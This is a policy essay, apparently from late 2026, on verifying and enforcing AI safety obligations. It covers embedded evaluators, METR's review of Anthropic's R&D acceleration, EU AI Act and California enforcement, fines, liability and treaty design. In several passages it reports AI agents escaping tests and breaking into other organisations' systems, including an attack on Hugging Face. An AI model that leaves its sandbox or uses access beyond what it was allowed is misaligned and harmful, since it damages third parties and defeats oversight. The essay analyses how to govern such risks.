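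The most revealing review so far examined the speed of research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main points.

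METR also checked a statement Anthropic had made about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI announced a larger programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

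Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the new program does not provide it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators can meet only staff OpenAI has approved, though they may suggest others. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

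Interviews work because it is hard for many people to tell the same false story consistently. Letting the company choose the witnesses removes most of that difficulty. A better rule would let evaluators pick names at random from the staff list, with a company lawyer present only to object to questions outside the agreed scope.

Apollo's right to publish is also limited. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

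Inspectors work under firmer terms in older industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production, where Charnock and colleagues note that on-site checks are routine. They recommend continuous assessments of AI companies, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would see whatever comparable employees see, and the company would have to give reasons for any refusal. The company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if the company failed to deal with them, to a government body.

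### Secrets, slow hardware and invisible research

Companies and governments worry that a verifier will take their secrets. An evaluator may overhear something valuable and later join a competitor, and a monitoring device could contain hidden spying equipment. Both risks have partial remedies. OpenAI's visitors used company devices that never left the building, and American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Rival governments could publish the design of a monitoring device, watch each other build it and take random samples apart.

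None of these precautions settles how much the public should learn. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that publishing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. That fear is reasonable, but such cuts let the company decide which evidence against it the public may see. A second reviewer outside the company, such as a government safety institute, could read the full version and say publicly whether it supports the report's conclusions.

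The hardware problem is mainly how long development would take. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, the most optimistic thought chip-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

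Companies have begun developing devices for checking compliance, on a small scale. Amodo is building a system that re-runs work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in being optimistic about the technology they develop, and a rack is far smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Parties that want an agreement before these devices are ready can start with chip counts, inspections and interviews, and add devices as tests show that they work.

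The speed of AI-assisted research is harder to check than either, because outsiders see only the models that a company releases. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added the unreleased models.

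Even insiders have trouble measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He notes that Anthropic has published less of this kind of data.

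An agreement that barred research from going more than, say, twice as fast as in 2025 would lead to repeated disputes. METR's own range for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8, so the same company could be well within the limit or far over it. Drafters would do better to limit things a verifier can count, such as the computing power a company gives to automated research, and to specify which models may do that research. Embedded evaluators could still report on the speed of research, and the parties could agree to meet if it rises sharply.

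## Enforcing duties on companies

The enforcement path is the series of steps from a suspected breach of a rule to a consequence for the company. The European Union has the most complete path for frontier AI, but the European Commission had taken only the earliest steps by December 2026. California has already gone to court, under laws that long predate AI.

### From a letter to a fine in Brussels

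The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A full case would go through five stages:

1. Information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and anything else it needs to judge whether a company is complying. Each request has to state a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
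2. Evaluation. If the answers are not enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. Measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a company's own promises binding and close the case.
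4. Fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing information, access or a requested measure can lead to the same fine as breaking the underlying duty.
5. Appeal. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators get a model's weights and all the access that employees have, and lets the Commission make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Sam Altman voluntarily promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which the Commission can compel. Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from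 the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of about ten years.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. This power comes from the procedural regulation. The articles on information, evaluation, measures and fines do not mention it, so a company given such an order might well argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted.

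The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

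After the summer's incidents, OpenAI voluntarily handed over documents about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic did the same for tests in which its models got into three organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office sent both companies formal requests, then more questions on 6 November. They replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission has fined neither company. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

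The Commission could still lose on whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers a model that escapes from a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Drafters in other jurisdictions can avoid this dispute by expressly covering any internal test from which a model could reach other people's systems.

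### California and the other states

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, does not report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The court sets a penalty based on how severe the breach is, up to $1 million per violation. The law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model.

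New York's attorney general will have similar powers from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, too, the attorney general has to sue to obtain a civil penalty.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI had told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas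 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Older laws may suit a careless test better than SB 53, which doesn't punish one as a breach in itself. Nuisance law also lets a court order a company to stop a dangerous practice. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for such an order, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. But companies cannot know in advance what a court will consider a nuisance.

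The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California can keep enforcing SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, all of which Attorney General Bonta opposed. Companies that expect a fourth attempt to succeed have less reason to spend money complying with state law.

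### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition for deterrence in 1968. If p is the probability that an offender has to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain from the breach, a calculating would-be offender complies when p × F is greater than G. The expected penalty in the game of pacing and racing uses the same arithmetic.

A fine of 3% of yearly revenue equals about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365), whatever the company's size. A fixed fine becomes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. The table assumes a company with yearly revenue of $60 billion.

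| Largest penalty | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.8 billion | 11 days |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 9 minutes |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 26 minutes |
| Proposed federal bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | 13 hours |

In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the bill in the last row. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. California's cap also applies to each violation, but the attorney general would have to prove 1,800 violations to match the EU's maximum against this company.

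Even a fine of 11 days' revenue may be too small to deter a breach, because the company may never have to pay it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Commission learns of a breach, a 60% chance that it then proves its case, and an 80% chance that the full fine survives an appeal. The probability that the company pays, p, is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. The expected fine is about $430 million, or 2.6 days' revenue, and the company profits from skipping a safety test if doing so gains it more than that. To deter a breach worth 30 days' revenue, the fine would have to be 125 days' revenue, about a third of yearly turnover.

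Fast growth weakens the fine further because the Commission calculates the maximum from the preceding year's turnover. If revenue has since tripled, the maximum is less than four days of current revenue. For small firms, the maximum is a larger share of turnover because it is never below €15 million. That is more than 3% of turnover for any company that earns less than €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times its yearly sales.

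The 50% chance of detection in the example may be too high. According to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, Bonta stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company that doesn't know this isn't weighing the gain from a deliberate breach, so a fine can influence it only by making better monitoring worth the cost.

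Regulators can raise the chance of detecting a breach without spending much by reducing fines for companies that report themselves. If a company expects a 24% chance of a $100 million fine for hiding a breach, it will prefer to confess when the fine for a reported breach is below $24 million. European cartel law already works roughly this way, which is how Daimler escaped a fine in the diesel case. An AI law could include a similar discount and double the fine for concealment.

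Becker's condition leaves out some consequences of being caught. A finding against a lab could drive away customers and staff, and make it easier for victims to sue. The best defence of California's law is that these consequences may matter more to a lab than a $1 million penalty. But they are hard to predict, and they will be small if customers care more about having the best model than about the finding.

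### Stopping a release

An order that keeps a model off the market can cost a company far more than a fine. If the $60 billion company makes a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a full suspension there costs it $12 billion a year in sales. After 55 days, the lost sales equal the largest possible fine, and they keep growing until the company complies. Rivals can also win its customers in the meantime, so a developer that broke a rule to release first loses that advantage.

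An order to stop can take effect much sooner than a fine, as Italy's action against ChatGPT shows. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The changes the authority wanted in 2023 were fairly easy to make, though, and a developer ordered to fix a deceptive model might need much longer.

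Orders can also take effect before anyone has proved negligence or calculated a suitable fine, which matters when the harm would be irreversible. But they can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Withdrawing a model would disrupt a hospital that had built its appointment system on it, and a regulator may hesitate for that reason. A narrower order could reduce the disruption by blocking only new customers, requiring the developer to switch off a dangerous feature, or letting existing users keep the previous version.

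A market ban would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it came from a test. To prevent such attacks, a regulator needs the power to halt a training run or a test, and only the authorities where the lab operates can easily enforce a halt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with a coordinated slowdown but said, according to Tom's Hardware, that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe. No frontier AI law in the EU or the three states clearly provides for shutting down a lab on those grounds.

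### Persuasion with something behind it

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, recommends that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a company does not cooperate. They drew this approach as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases end. The levels above it are warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when a company starts complying.

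The argument for starting gently and escalating is that companies differ and regulators can't tell in advance which kind they face. Some want to obey and need advice, and immediate punishment may teach them to hide problems. Others obey only when the penalties for disobeying are high enough, and they exploit a regulator that only talks. Escalating gradually deals with both kinds and saves the regulator's time for the companies that need it.

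The threat of the harshest penalty makes a regulator's attempts at persuasion effective. Suppose complying with an information request and fixing what it reveals would cost a lab $50 million, while refusing would bring a certain fine of $20 million and might lead to an order to withdraw a model, which would cost another $500 million. The lab complies if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 6%, because 6% of $500 million is $30 million, the difference between the cost of complying and the fine. If it is sure that the regulator will never order a withdrawal, it pays the fine and keeps refusing. Every milder measure becomes weaker too, because the lab knows that ignoring it won't lead to a withdrawal order.

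A sanction can be too severe to be credible. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will find it politically impossible to use except for the most extreme offences, and companies will know this. The remedy is to have intermediate steps, and the Commission has several, including its power to turn a company's promises into binding commitments. Its difficulty is more likely to be political. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the Commission will back down, even a well-designed pyramid of sanctions won't deter them.

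SB 53 has the opposite problem, since its only sanction beyond a warning letter is a capped fine. An attorney general who needs a stronger remedy has to turn to nuisance law or another general statute. The nuclear industry had a better arrangement, because a regulator willing to close a plant backed INPO's inspectors.

Some evidence supports starting with persuasion. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and found that compliance improved more where managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But nursing-home inspectors visit often, and a home that fails one inspection can usually correct the fault before the next. If a lab loses control of a dangerous model, there may be no later chance to correct the fault. It is therefore sensible for a regulator to begin with persuasion for a late report or an incomplete document,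 and with a temporary stop for anything that could cause irreversible harm.

### Courts and insurers

A victim can sue a company for damages without waiting for a regulator to act. The amount depends on the harm, so no legislature has to guess the right fine, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

The strongest objection is that victims often cannot prove causation. Suppose a terrorist used a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend's advice to make a poison. A victim would have to show that the chatbot made a difference and that it helped because the developer was careless. Much of the evidence would be on the developer's servers.

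Courts and legislatures have dealt with similar problems by changing who has to prove what. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that injured her before she was born. California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court presume a causal link if the link is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive protects only individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it. A simple rule for AI would presume causation whenever a developer failed to keep logs that would have settled the question. This would work well for attacks by agents, which leave records, but less well for the poisoner, who also had other sources.

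Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Under his proposal, if one near miss in 1,000 would turn into a $500 billion disaster that nobody could pay for, the developer would pay an extra $500 million for each near miss. The calculation depends on a probability that experts would dispute. The proposal also conflicts with a US Supreme Court rule that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so legislatures would probably have to authorise it.

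Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available. Developers couldn't operate without an insurer, which would give insurers a reason to inspect labs and the power to insist on changes. But insurers would struggle to set prices without past claims, and no private firm could pay for the worst disasters. If every insurer refused cover, the requirement would unintentionally stop developers from operating.

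American nuclear law is a partial model for AI liability. Operators have to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays into a shared fund, at roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Five AI developers that each promised $10 billion in the same way would create a $50 billion fund, and each would have a strong interest in how carefully the other four behaved. However, the nuclear scheme limits the operators' liability, so the public carries the risk above the limit. No scheme could insure against a worldwide loss of control over AI, because there might be nobody left to pay or receive the money. Insurance would help with that danger only if the insurers' inspections prevented it.

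### Customers and suppliers

Governments that buy AI can write safety conditions into their contracts without passing a new law. A contract could require an outside audit, prompt reporting of incidents and access for a safety institute. A company that lost government work worth 3% of its revenue for one year would lose revenue equal to the EU's maximum fine. Under the American False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies about meeting such conditions can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the payment.

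The main objection to procurement conditions is that a government may use its purchasing power against safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Procurement conditions are safer when published rules apply them to every supplier and an independent body can review their use. They have little effect on a developer that does not want government contracts.

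Cloud companies can act against a lab faster than any government customer can. A lab that rents chips from a cloud company cannot continue a training run once the company suspends its account. A chip maker has less control because it usually can't switch off chips it has already sold, but it can withhold the next delivery.

This gives private companies a great deal of power with no right of appeal. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts. The network was offline for about a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. The conflict of interest would be greater in AI, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power to developers in which they have invested, and sell competing models. Any of them could present an attack on a competitor as a safety measure.

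The law could let cloud providers act quickly while removing some of their discretion. It could allow a provider to suspend a customer for 72 hours on published grounds, such as evidence that an AI agent is attacking other systems. The suspension would then end unless a regulator confirmed it, and the customer could appeal to a court. In less urgent cases, the provider would act only on the regulator's order. This rule would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, so the regulator would also need the power to order the developer to stop.

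## Bringing states in and keeping them in

No court can make a government obey in the way that a court can make a company obey a regulator. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that a wronged state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a penalty. Barrett (2000) notes that states can choose whether to join a treaty and, once they have joined, whether to comply. A treaty therefore has to enforce itself, which means that each member must be better off staying in and complying than leaving or cheating, given how the others will respond.

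### Why only three states out of ten join

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple model to show how hard it is to bring states into a treaty and keep them in. Suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI development. A state that restrains gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that restrains alone loses 1.5, so without a treaty no state restrains and each gets 0. If all ten restrain, each gets 7.5.

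Now suppose any state can join a treaty whose members do whatever is best for them as a group and always keep their word.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 if they restrain | 2 | Restraint doesn't pay, so both stop |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | Nobody leaves, because the other two would stop and the leaver would get 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | One leaves, because the other three would carry on and the leaver would get 3 |
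| 10 | 7.5 | – | One leaves, because the other nine would carry on and the leaver would get 9 |

Only a treaty with three members is stable. No outsider wants to become the fourth, because joining would cut its payoff from 3 to 1.5. Together, the ten states get 22.5 out of a possible 75.

A penalty on outsiders can remove the incentive to leave. In a treaty with more than three members, a state that leaves saves 2.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so it gains 1.5 however many members there are. A penalty of 1.5 on each outsider cancels that gain, and a slightly larger one makes all ten states want to be members. But the members also have to be willing to impose it. If nine members face one holdout, each of them would gain only 1 from its joining, so they won't accept a loss of much more than 1 each to punish it.

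The model also implies that a treaty attracts the most members when they gain the least from it. If each state gives up 9.5 instead of 2.5 by restraining itself, all ten join without any penalty, because if one left, the other nine would lose by continuing. But each then gains only 0.5. Barrett concludes that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

If three states join an agreement to pace AI and seven stay out, the three might achieve very little. Pacing AI is largely a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the least restrained state. The model understates this difficulty because it adds up the benefits of each state's restraint, so three members still achieve something.

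### A treaty between two leaders

AI also differs from the model in a helpful way, because few states have frontier developers to restrain. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers". A few other governments matter mainly because of what their companies supply. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed to print them.

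In Barrett's model, full cooperation is possible when there are few states. If there were only three states and restraint still cost 2.5, all three would join. Two states would be enough if restraint cost 1.5. Each would get 0.5 under the treaty, but a state that quit would get nothing, because the other would quit too. This works only if each can see the other quitting in time to respond.

Real rivals aren't identical, though. Trump claimed in September that America led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Who gains from a limit then depends on its form. A cap on training compute would hold back the leader while the follower caught up, whereas a ban on all large new training runs would preserve the American lead. Each government has a reason to prefer the version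 the other would reject, so an agreement would probably have to include something else the losing side wants, such as chips or lower tariffs.

More states will also matter to an agreement as training gets cheaper. Trump may unintentionally slow this. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him saying that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, fewer countries will host the hardware an agreement has to cover, at least until non-American companies build their own data centres.

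### Terms that bring states in

Negotiators have several ways to change the payoffs, and most treaties that work use more than one.

Under a **minimum participation clause**, an agreement binds nobody until a stated set of parties has joined. If the clause in Barrett's model requires all ten states, each state gets 7.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, so all ten join. But if nine have joined and one holds out, the nine would get 6.5 each by going ahead without it, so they are tempted to rewrite the clause. A holdout that expects this will wait, because it would then get 9.

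To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, several of which have never ratified it. The threshold for an AI treaty should be based on computing power, as Montreal's was on consumption, because 50 states without large data centres would add little. The treaty should also require ratification by the United States and China, since neither is likely to restrain its AI development while the other is unrestricted.

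**Trade measures** punish states that stay out. Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that this ban also stopped producers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. The agreement began with 24 countries, and every UN member eventually ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such penalty.

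Trade measures were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Substitutes for the chemicals existed, scientists agreed on the cause of ozone loss, and most countries expected to gain more than they spent. AI has no harmless substitute that does the same job.

William Nordhaus proposed a more general version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a common carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. In his simulations of 15 regions, a small tariff kept a large club together when the carbon price was moderate. At the highest price he tried, $100 a tonne, many regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. As in Barrett's model, a more demanding agreement needs a larger penalty.

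An AI club could sell advanced chips, cloud computing and the best models only to members. That would matter a great deal to a country that needs all three, but much less to China, which makes its own chips and models. The club would also need the United States as a member to be useful.

Enforcing an agreement costs its members money, but it may also increase membership. McEvoy found that environmental agreements with costly enforcement form in fewer circumstances but attract more members when they do. With Barrett's numbers, if inspections add 1 to each member's cost, restraint costs 3.5, and the smallest group for which it is worthwhile grows from three states to four.

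**Side payments** reward states that join. A fourth state's restraint is worth 1 to each of the three members, or 3 in total, and it needs only 1.5 to be no worse off, so the members could pay it that much and still gain. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund in 1990 that pays poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. A side payment for AI might be access to chips, or help with testing and security. But states that would have joined anyway might hold out for payment.

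Payments may work best early and penalties later. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* found, using a model, that rewards matter most while few parties cooperate, and that penalties become useful once many do. The paper expresses doubt that climate negotiators could follow this sequence exactly, because penalties between states are so hard to impose.

**Matching commitments** tie each state's effort to the other's. Suppose a state loses 1.5 for each unit of restraint it exercises, and both states gain 1 each from that unit. A state acting alone would lose 0.5 overall, so it has no reason to act. If the other state has promised to match every unit, the first state gains 2 and loses 1.5, so it goes ahead. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses such promises and warns that they become cheap talk if both countries can go back on them.

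### Export controls as a bargaining tool

The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

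Export controls can slow a rival whatever it does, but they can help bring it into an agreement only if the government imposing them publishes what the rival must do to have them lifted. The American controls are meant to preserve a lead, and they offer China no such terms. Having them lifted may also be becoming less valuable to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, as it tries to build its own. He also thinks China is many years behind. If he is right about both, American chips will be worth most as a concession in the next few years.

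### Making it costly to leave

States also leave treaties. In 2013 alone, Canada withdrew from the UN convention on desertification and an agreement on tropical timber. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* notes that many governments find it easier to leave an environmental agreement than to join one.

A notice period gives the other members time to react before a state leaves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stay for four years and then give a year's notice. An AI treaty's notice period should be longer than the time a departing state would need to gain a decisive lead, and inspections should continue until it ends. Otherwise a state could prepare in secret and give notice on the day its training run was ready.

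Member states could also pay a deposit. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, countries pay into a common fund and get money back according to how much they cut their emissions. A state that leaves forfeits future refunds. This might restrain a middling power, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would probably give up the money.

### Deterrence by sabotage

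States could impose a much harsher penalty without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Meta's current chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If each side expects this response, neither tries to gain sole control.

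*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, for a situation in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The name is modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They could tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that nobody strikes a harmless project by mistake.

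Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the analogy in 2025. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger has appeared, based on uncertain intelligence about what a computer cluster is doing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a training run would give its rival a decisive advantage. If its estimates are accurate and it attacks in every such case, nine in ten of its attacks will hit projects that posed no such threat. But if it waits until it is certain, it may be too late.

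The damage might not last either. A developer with copies of its model and code elsewhere loses time and hardware but can start again. And a state whose territory is struck might retaliate with weapons of its own.

Accidents like the Hugging Face attack are another danger. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. The mistake would be even more likely if both sides had a policy of covert cyberattacks.

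Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later that year, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that nuclear powers have also lived with unclear red lines, and that a threat can deter without being certain. This is true, and a good reason to expect some caution from both governments. But such deterrence gets safer as each side learns more about the other's projects. The inspections needed to learn this are also most of what a treaty would need, so governments that could agree on them would have less need to rely on missiles.

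### What treaties have achieved

The largest review of the evidence on whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. It collected 224 studies that measured what treaties changed, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. The studies covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, the sea, and security.

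Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. Transparency and oversight provisions did not seem able to by themselves. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments saw as normal behaviour, rather than through slow legal processes.

The finding on enforcement supports Barrett, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. States choose which treaties to join and which to back with penalties, so treaties with penalties may have succeeded because their members already wanted them to. Few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, so there are few cases to compare. The review also describes the average treaty, and its finding may not apply to an unusual one, such as an AI agreement between two governments with thousands of specialists watching each other.

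Scholars had long debated whether treaties need penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their agreements. They thought most breaches come from ambiguous wording or a lack of money and skilled officials, so the sensible response is to clarify the text and help the offender. In a passage Barrett quotes, they described the power to impose sanctions as "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted".

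George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered a year later that high compliance proves little if the treaties are undemanding. For example, a driver who never goes above 60 will always comply with a limit of 100. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it, and argued that states avoid deep treaties because they are unwilling or unable to enforce them.

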